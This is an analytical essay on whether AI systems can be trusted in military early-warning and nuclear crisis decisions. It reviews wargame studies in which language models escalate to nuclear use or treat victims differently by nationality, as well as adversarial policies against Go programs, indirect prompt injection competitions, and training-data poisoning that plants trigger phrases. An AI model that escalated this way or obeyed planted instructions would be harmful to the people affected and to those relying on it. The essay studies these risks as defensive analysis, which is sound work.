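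They found these images with a program that searched for cases where the trend reversed, then confirmed the reversal on models the search had not used. Randomly selected images kept the positive trend, so chance sampling alone doesn't explain the reversal. However, a search for bad cases cannot show how likely a crisis is to resemble them. The size of the problem also varied a lot. In a collection of sketches, the trend was clearly negative only for a subset of about 6 per cent.

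The trend can also reverse when training data combines a misleading cue with wrong labels and the models learn to reproduce those labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this reversal on satellite images. Stopping the training early preserved the positive trend. Military training data may well contain wrong labels, since analysts can't always find out what a vehicle was carrying.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, did better. Salaudeen and colleagues tested several on the subsets their search had found, and models that were more accurate on familiar images still tended to be more accurate on these subsets. They caution that the models may have seen these public images in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that CLIP, a well-known vision-language model, owed much of its success on sketches and other artistic renderings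 to similar images in its training data. Very large training sets can therefore help by making many unusual inputs familiar, but the internet has far more sketches than satellite images of nuclear forces in a crisis.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model scored 96.1 per cent on familiar sentence pairs, 86.0 per cent on a second collection and 49.7 per cent on a third, where guessing would give 50. After accounting for familiar accuracy, they found no consistent relationship between doing well on one unfamiliar test and doing well on another. The largest models had about 32 billion parameters and are weaker than today's leading ones, but the results are still a reason not to treat success in a single simulated crisis as proof of general robustness.

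Some weaknesses disappear as models improve. *ProbeLLM* (2026) grouped the failures of language models by type and found that models with lower error rates also had fewer types of failure (a correlation of 0.86). In *FailureScope* (2026), smaller open models failed every problem in a group about people's ages, while commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet failed at most 20 per cent. But the commercial models still failed 77 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest tasks.

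Developers can also work on weak spots directly, but average accuracy may fall. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two small vision-language models on images in which the usual visual shortcuts give the wrong answer. Their accuracy rose on such images but fell on ordinary ones. A buyer who looked only at average accuracy might reject a version that would make fewer severe errors.

### How both findings can be true

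Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were almost equally accurate. A system that is much better than another on familiar cases will probably be better on many unfamiliar ones too. But a difference between 99.1 and 99.2 per cent gives little reason to prefer either system in a crisis.

A buyer also can't use the line to predict how far accuracy will fall. Researchers can draw it only after testing models on shifted cases with known answers, which nobody has for the next crisis. Some methods are designed to predict accuracy on new data without the answers, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail for subgroups in which a misleading cue is strongly tied to the answer. The chest drain is a cue of this kind.

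Finally, each point on the line is an average, so a model can misread every case in which an army moves its launchers out of fear and still stay very close to the line, if such cases are rare in the test. A large gain in accuracy on familiar cases is therefore decent evidence that a system will make fewer errors overall in new conditions, but weak evidence that it will correctly read the few cases that could start a war.

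### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The usual remedy is to have the system pass doubtful cases to a person, which is called deferral. The system calculates the uncertainty of each answer and defers when it exceeds a threshold. It may base this calculation on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or on how much the input differs from the training examples.

Setting aside a model's least confident answers can work very well on familiar data. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model made 89 errors on 1,218 test prompts, and 64 of them were in the least confident fifth of its answers. Setting that fifth aside cut the error rate from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent.

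Deferring uncertain cases can also backfire. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that use X-rays and patient records to identify 25 conditions in intensive care. When the main model deferred its uncertain cases, a standard measure of how well it separated patients with a condition from those without fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on average. The models were often unsure when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about rarer conditions, although their overall calibration had looked good. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the score with deferral to 0.76, even though overall calibration got worse.

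Comparing inputs with the training data can also miss the cases that cause errors. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such methods catch stark outliers but are poor at detecting subtle changes in how an image was taken, even when those changes lead to errors. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that detection became much worse as a misleading cue became more common in the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the images that differed most from the training set, but this did not reveal the cases on which better models did worse.

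Another option is to train several copies of a model and defer when they disagree. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of classifiers disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of images showing the same types of object in unusual settings. Disagreement can therefore be a useful sign that an input is new.

None of these methods is likely to help when the meaning of a signal changes. A coalition partner's Russian tank looks just like the Russian tanks in the training data, so the image contains nothing unusual to detect, and several copies of the model would probably all classify the tank as an enemy. The best protection is a soldier who knows both which tanks the software labels as enemy and which tanks the allies have. Kuntz recommends training soldiers to spot such mismatches.

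### How well language models decline to answer

Language models can say that they don't know, but many do so too rarely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as what dose to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24 per cent less often on average than their counterparts without it. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found internal signs that reasoning models could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they failed to decline.

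The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. Some current models are much more cautious on factual questions, as the 4 per cent hallucination rate of two Gemini 4 versions indicates. Caution also depends on the format of the question. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), when one set of ambiguous questions offered "unknown" as an answer, several models chose it in 99 or 100 per cent of cases.

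A model that often declines to answer may not decline at the right times. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent made almost no difference. An officer who asked such a model to be more careful in a crisis would get roughly the same behaviour as before.

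Leading models respond better to the threshold, but still imperfectly. Moon describes a study by Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining to answer earned points equal to the threshold, such as 0.9. Four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

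### The cost of deferring too often

A system that deferred every case would make no errors of its own, but it would be useless. Suppose a warning centre handles 1,000 tracks a day in peacetime and its software defers 2 per cent of them to an officer. At ten minutes each, those 20 tracks take less than three and a half hours. In a crisis, the centre might receive 3,000 tracks a day and the software might defer 30 per cent of them as unfamiliar. Reviewing those 900 tracks would take 150 hours, so more than six officers would have to work around the clock.

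The officers could check each track more quickly or let the tracks wait, but a launch warning that waits an hour for review is effectively missed. Commanders could also raise the threshold so that the software defers less, but it would then decide more of the unfamiliar cases itself.

Deferring cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer does better than the system on those cases. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, the reviewer was a larger AI model. Deferring the least confident 10 per cent of answers raised the combined accuracy from 92.7 to 93.4 per cent, but deferring half of all answers lowered it to 87.7 per cent, because the larger model was less accurate on this task. Human reviewers can also do worse than the system, as the Vincennes crew did when they misread an aircraft that their computer had tracked correctly.

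Peacetime may leave the officers who review an AI system's hardest cases poorly prepared. Pfaff warns that people's attention can wane when they mostly monitor displays, and that their skills can decay when they rely on AI. A system that rarely refers cases to officers gives them little practice, and may then send them hundreds on the first day of a crisis.

*READY or Not* (2026) judges AI agents in business and the human review of their work as one system, on reliability, oversight and cost. A warning centre could do the same by sending its officers hundreds of deferred cases in one shift and counting the severe errors that still get through.

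## What simulated crises reveal about language models

Armed forces have long used wargames, in which people play the leaders of opposing states, to study decisions under pressure. Researchers can do something similar with language models by describing an invented crisis and asking what a government should do next. They can run the same crisis many times and measure how often, and how far, the models escalate.

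Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common, and that violent or nuclear actions were outliers that appeared in most of the models.

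*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other early studies. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed what models decided.

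Reports on simulated crises often give one alarming percentage, which can combine three different things: a model's average tendency to pick forceful options, the spread of its choices when researchers rerun the same crisis, and its most extreme choice. That extreme choice may come up only once in thousands of runs, but it could do more harm than all the others together.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

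The best-known recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026) of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games over 329 turns, with six games for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Every turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each action had a numerical value that the models could not see, such as 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

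At least one side reached 450 or above in 95 per cent of games. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model picked such actions at most 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because an average game had about 31 actions. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching 450, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The actions above 450 also include a threat against major cities (850) and a final warning (950), so the 95 per cent may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

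The games show a large difference between scenarios, but they show little about how much results vary when the same players repeat a scenario, since hardly any combination of players and scenario came up twice. Each model has 14 results, counting both sides of its game against itself. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six results without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its median peak was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

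Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy first strike. The other two came from a rule Payne added to imitate accidents. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) in the other. It described that campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", but the rule turned it into an attack on cities.

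One objection in the critique is that accidents could only make things worse, and that they happened 46 times in 21 games. Another is that Payne describes GPT-5.2 in one passage as willing to reach full nuclear war, although he explains elsewhere that it never chose to. Both objections are fair. Claude never reached full nuclear war, but luck probably helped. It got to 850 in nine of its results, and from there an accidental jump of two steps leads to full war. If Claude chose 850 once in each, and jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely (Payne does not give the odds), its chance of avoiding an accidental nuclear war was between 39 and 74 per cent. Still, the accidents were so destructive only because the models had already escalated close to full nuclear war.

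Claude never chose full nuclear war in its 14 games, but this is also weak evidence about its choices. If it had a 10 per cent chance of choosing full nuclear war in each game, it would avoid doing so in all 14 games 23 per cent of the time. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the rate that would produce such a record only one time in 20, which for 14 games is about 19 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, in 21 games. Payne finds this alarming, but the upper limit for 21 games is 13 per cent, so as many as one such game in eight might include a concession.

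### Misjudging the other side

Payne's record of how the models predicted the other side's next move measures misjudgment more directly than the models' own choices do. A prediction can be compared with the actual move, but there is no set of correct answers for what a leader should do in a crisis.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
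| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Claude was best on every measure. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Gemini on average, but it badly underestimated its opponent more often (11 per cent against 8 per cent). That difference could be due to chance, and the two models faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, while Gemini tended to expect too much aggression, which may have encouraged Gemini to escalate.

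Some of the worst forecasts came just before a deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, predicted an all-out conventional attack (100). GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign (725), which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities. Expecting restraint was accurate for most of both games but wrong on the turns that decided them.

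### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is much larger, although each crisis lasts only one question. Scale AI built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies and announced it on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a named country and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order.

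| Model | Threat or use of nuclear weapons | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers in five runs | Use of nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 34% | 0.98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 42% | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 27% | 0.89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | 21% | under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13% | 1.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 20% | 0.74% |
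| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 17% | 0.65% |

The three columns rank the models differently. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model and gave the most consistent answers, but also chose nuclear use most often. ERNIE chose nuclear options least often overall, but chose nuclear use at least 65 times as often as GPT-5.2. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.5, which could easily be due to chance with only eight models. A buyer who wanted to avoid the most extreme advice would learn little from the average.

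All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. DeepSeek gave 78 per cent of its nuclear answers on prompts where other runs produced a non-nuclear answer. Repeating a prompt is therefore a better check on DeepSeek than on Gemini, whose answers changed less.

The benchmark has no correct answers, so none of these figures is an error rate. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be appropriate because their doctrines differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that called the threat existential and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, clearly raising the rate of nuclear options for three of the eight models, by four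 to eight percentage points.

Claude never chose nuclear use in 29,580 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of nuclear use would be about one in 10,000. But they came from only 76 scenarios. If the concern is that an unusual situation could lead Claude to recommend a nuclear strike, the sample is in effect 76 situations, and the limit is about 4 per cent.

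### The same crisis in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages. The models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the contest immediately with no risk of retaliation. Alpha is losing in one version, level with the other country in another, and already winning in a third. Each model played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

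When the countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs but only 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was winning (13 per cent of runs against 53 per cent), but it launched in every French and Portuguese run. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

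A launch is the most extreme action available in this experiment, so the average launch rate is also the rate of the most extreme action. That rate determines how much the responses vary. At a launch rate of 40 per cent, 30 runs with identical prompts led to 12 launches and 18 decisions not to launch.

A model that never launches under one set of conditions may still launch under another. In the level version, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 English runs, a result that would have about a one-in-20 chance if its true launch rate were 10 per cent. In Portuguese, it launched in 30 per cent of runs.

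Touchent also tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning mattered more. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs if it was not told which language to reason in. An instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, although it contained nothing about strategy. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

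The Japanese reasoning often mentioned civilian deaths or moral duty, although the prompt mentioned neither. Even in English, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 runs where it used moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. Subtle differences in wording could also have contributed, because Claude Opus translated the prompts, although the Japanese effect appeared in Gemini too.

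### How much depends on the set-up

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It chose to use nuclear weapons in under 0.01 per cent of its benchmark answers, reached 450 or above in nine of its 14 results in Payne's games, and launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's contest. The tasks differ, and none of these figures measures a general readiness to use nuclear weapons.

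The games reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and one prompt included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". In Touchent's, the model's leaders expected it to win, and launching was always the surest way to do so.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) left out such goals. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when that side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

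Training may matter as well. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models learn from writing about nuclear strategy that focuses much more on threats and resolve than on backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

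Payne replies that some historical grounding is useful, and that the same prompts produced very different behaviour from different models. He also had each model play both sides. The differences between models show that the prompts do not determine everything, but the prompts could still have made all the models escalate more.

Models may also treat the crisis as fiction, in which a launch kills nobody. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The benchmark used no such framing and named real countries, yet models refused only six times in about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. That fits the idea that games encourage extreme choices, though the experiments differ in many other ways.

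Another objection is that no real command would let a chatbot decide. Payne agrees in King's College London's *shall we play a game*, a summary of his own study, that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but he expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets and assessing escalation. Scale AI opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues argue that models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. None of the three main 2026 experiments included a person who could reject the models' advice, so they cannot show how much of it people would accept.

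Panda and Reddie add that a game between models provides data about models, not human leaders. That is a serious problem for studying how people behave in a crisis, but much less so for deciding whether a model should draft a commander's options. Matlin (2026) sensibly suggests in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures, but that passing one does not show the model is safe to use.

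### Whether newer models behave differently

The main experiments of 2026 did not test an older model and its successor in the same crisis, so the evidence on progress is indirect. Escalation has not disappeared since 2024. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight models escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion. Payne also noticed that his models resembled an earlier generation he had tested in simple games of cooperation and betrayal, in which Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's were highly cooperative.

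More capable models are not consistently restrained either. In Touchent's English runs, when the countries were level, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, launched in 33 per cent of runs. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent, and Opus 4.6, the largest, never launched. But when Alpha was losing, Opus launched in 90 per cent of runs and Haiku in 10 per cent.

An informal test from November 2026 suggests that newer models can still be very sensitive to details. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a choice in which a strike would save 1,000 of a country's own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese or Iranian, and in none of 32 when they were American. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, though it comes from one scenario on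 a personal blog. Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of the pattern and Opus 5.5 showed none, so a military that had tested only Opus would not have known to look for it in Sonnet.

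## Errors that an opponent causes on purpose

If the nationality of the victims can change what a model recommends, an opponent who knows this can choose which nationality appears in the model's input. An average error rate does not reliably predict how often an opponent will cause such errors.

The early-warning system in the earlier example has an error rate of one in a million and raises one false alarm a century if no one interferes with it. If an opponent finds one kind of event that the system always misreads, and can stage it at will, the error rate on staged events is 100 per cent, even though the rate on ordinary events is still one in a million.

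How much this matters depends on how likely an opponent is to try it. If the chance of an attempt is one in ten each year, the system will average one induced false alarm a decade, ten times its natural rate. Cutting the natural rate to one in ten million would not change the induced rate, as long as the opponent could still find and stage one of the remaining errors. But there are some errors an opponent cannot cause. Nobody could have arranged the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that led to the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The relevant measure is therefore the worst error the opponent could cause, weighted by the chance that the opponent tries to cause it. An opponent can also choose the timing, so induced errors are more likely to come in a crisis, when they do the most harm.

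### Errors that random tests miss

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed that a system can pass a very large random test and still have errors that are easy to find. They trained a small neural network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. A program that searched for errors found them close to typical points. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

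On this task, making errors rarer does little to increase the average distance from an input to the nearest error. That distance can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − e) ÷ √n, where e is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − e) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share e of the area to its right. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from one in 100 to one in a million, only doubles this limit, from about 0.10 to 0.21.

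Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, starting from settings that produced no errors. Training improved its average loss, the quantity that training minimises, but after 1,000 steps they could again find errors by deliberately searching for them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometry of the two spheres probably does not explain practical cases by itself, partly because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

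### The Go programs that lost to a weak player

The clearest experiment used the board game Go, which computers already played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, through games against a fixed copy of it. This took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training.

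A new program won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that a human player would notice. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of a typical game and often fell only one move before the capture, so anyone relying on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

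KataGo lost less often when it searched further ahead. But it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

The attackers could run KataGo as often as they liked, which a real opponent may not be able to do. Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attackers' program won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years.

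*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first added ring positions to KataGo's training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but when that attacker was trained further, it won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but it lost 81 per cent of games to a new attacker that had used less than 5 per cent as much computing. The third defence, a different type of neural network, lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker trained against it.

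The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent when the defender examined eight times as many positions per move. Defending against a known attack also took little computing, and over the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully secure.

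Those experiments are two to four years old. Newer work finds similar weaknesses in other game-playing programs, though in much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured the effect of removing some of a program's possible moves. In a simplified poker game with 50 states, an adversary that chose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal, and in a version with 5,531 states, 4.8 times. A test that used random removal would have underestimated the danger in both games, and by more in the larger one.

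In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a program scored 240 when it played with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a player trained to find its weaknesses. The program had come to rely on players always moving around each other clockwise. A naval drone trained only with its own fleet might rely on a similar habit, which a hostile captain would have no reason to follow.

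### Whether newer language models are harder to manipulate

Making a model larger does not reliably protect it from attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on models that sort text into categories. On film reviews, the attack nearly always worked against the smallest model but worked less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam emails, however, a model about 50 times larger than another was easier to fool.

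Training on examples of attacks worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attackers' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and larger models needed fewer examples. But at every size tested, when defenders doubled their computing, attackers could keep up by less than doubling theirs. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so it may eventually pass to the defenders.

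Language models that read emails, web pages or intercepted messages can also mistake text in this material for instructions. Planting such text is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the model's final answer.

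Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the correlation between attack success and scores on a science test was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance.

Opus was less safe than even the 0.5 per cent success rate implies. Participants succeeded at least once in 13 (35 per cent) of the 37 scenarios they tried against it. They also continued to succeed at a roughly steady rate as they made more attempts. With a success rate of 0.5 per cent, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The participants had unusual advantages, however, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for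 attacks of this kind.

The results give some evidence of progress. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against the smallest model and 0.5 per cent against the largest. When the organisers replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. However, participants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favours the newer model. Defended Go programs also looked secure until somebody trained a new attacker against them.

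In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks, such as fixing software and organising files, and found that larger and newer models were not consistently harder to attack. By one measure, attacks succeeded in 26 per cent of runs against GPT-5 and 13 per cent against the newer GPT-5.4, but in 8 per cent against GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model. For Google's small Flash-Lite model, the rate rose from 18 per cent in version 2.5 to 42 per cent in version 3.1. Some of these differences depend on the scoring. When an automated check for concrete damage was used, the rates were 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 20 per cent for GPT-5.4, less than half the improvement shown by the first measure.

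GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94 per cent of attacked runs, at about the same rate as without an attack, but it often carried out the planted instructions as well. A buyer who measured only task completion would not have noticed the problem.

Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which may resist manipulation better. But the evidence so far suggests that this resistance depends more on how developers train and protect a model than on its general ability.

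### False data in a crisis

An opponent could broadcast false sensor readings during a crisis, or plant a report for an analyst's language model to find. Either could get past checks that catch ordinary mistakes. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials stopped the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence. If someone had planted a false cargo manifest, they might have found apparent confirmation of the chatbot's report instead. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. An opponent who knew this could have simulated hundreds.

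An opponent could corrupt a model's training data long before a crisis. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. 250 such documents were enough for every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, and would therefore need more documents to corrupt a larger model, which learns from more text.

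Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The study shows that developers cannot count on a larger training set to dilute corrupted data, although in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the study does not show that so few documents could make a model subtly misread a crisis.

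### Who would want the error

A state preparing a surprise attack wants its opponent's system to miss the preparations, and a state hiding missile launchers for its own protection wants the system to miss the launchers. Attempts to cause misses are therefore likely to be common in peacetime as well as in war.

An opponent can benefit from causing false alarms on a battlefield. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that decoys can occupy the people who check a system's detections, perhaps until they have to ignore the system. A real attack might then go unnoticed.

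A false warning of a nuclear attack is much more dangerous for the state that causes it, because that state may be the target of the response. Suppose its leaders think the warning has a one-in-1,000 chance of provoking a nuclear strike that would kill 10 million of their people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, and few military advantages would be worth that. Rivals therefore have a strong reason not to cause nuclear false alarms for each other, and even to help prevent them.

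A third state or an armed group might gain from a war between its enemies, so it does not have the same reason for restraint. It would also face little retaliation if nobody traced the deception back to it. This is an inference from incentives and does not show how likely such an attempt is. But a government that considers only its main rival's motives could underestimate the risk.

A rival that only wants an AI system to miss something could still start a crisis by accident. If it tampered with a radar station's software to hide a military exercise and the other side found out, leaders who no longer trusted their own forces could strike first. CSET recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations against other countries' AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to take similar precautions.

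### What an attacker needs

The main reply to these worries is that attacks are much harder in the field than in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues put printed patterns on a Jeep to hide it from software that analyses drone video. In digital tests, such patterns had cut detection to almost zero. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone was more than about 100 feet up, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. At realistic military distances, the patterns might need to be as big as football fields.

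Attackers' knowledge of the target mattered less than a defender might hope. In a simple digital test, attackers who knew everything about an image classifier cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, and attackers who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. The results for language models are more encouraging for defenders. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same models running in different software, only 22 per cent worked. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, explicitly warning the models about planted instructions cut attackers' success rate from 58 to 14 per cent.

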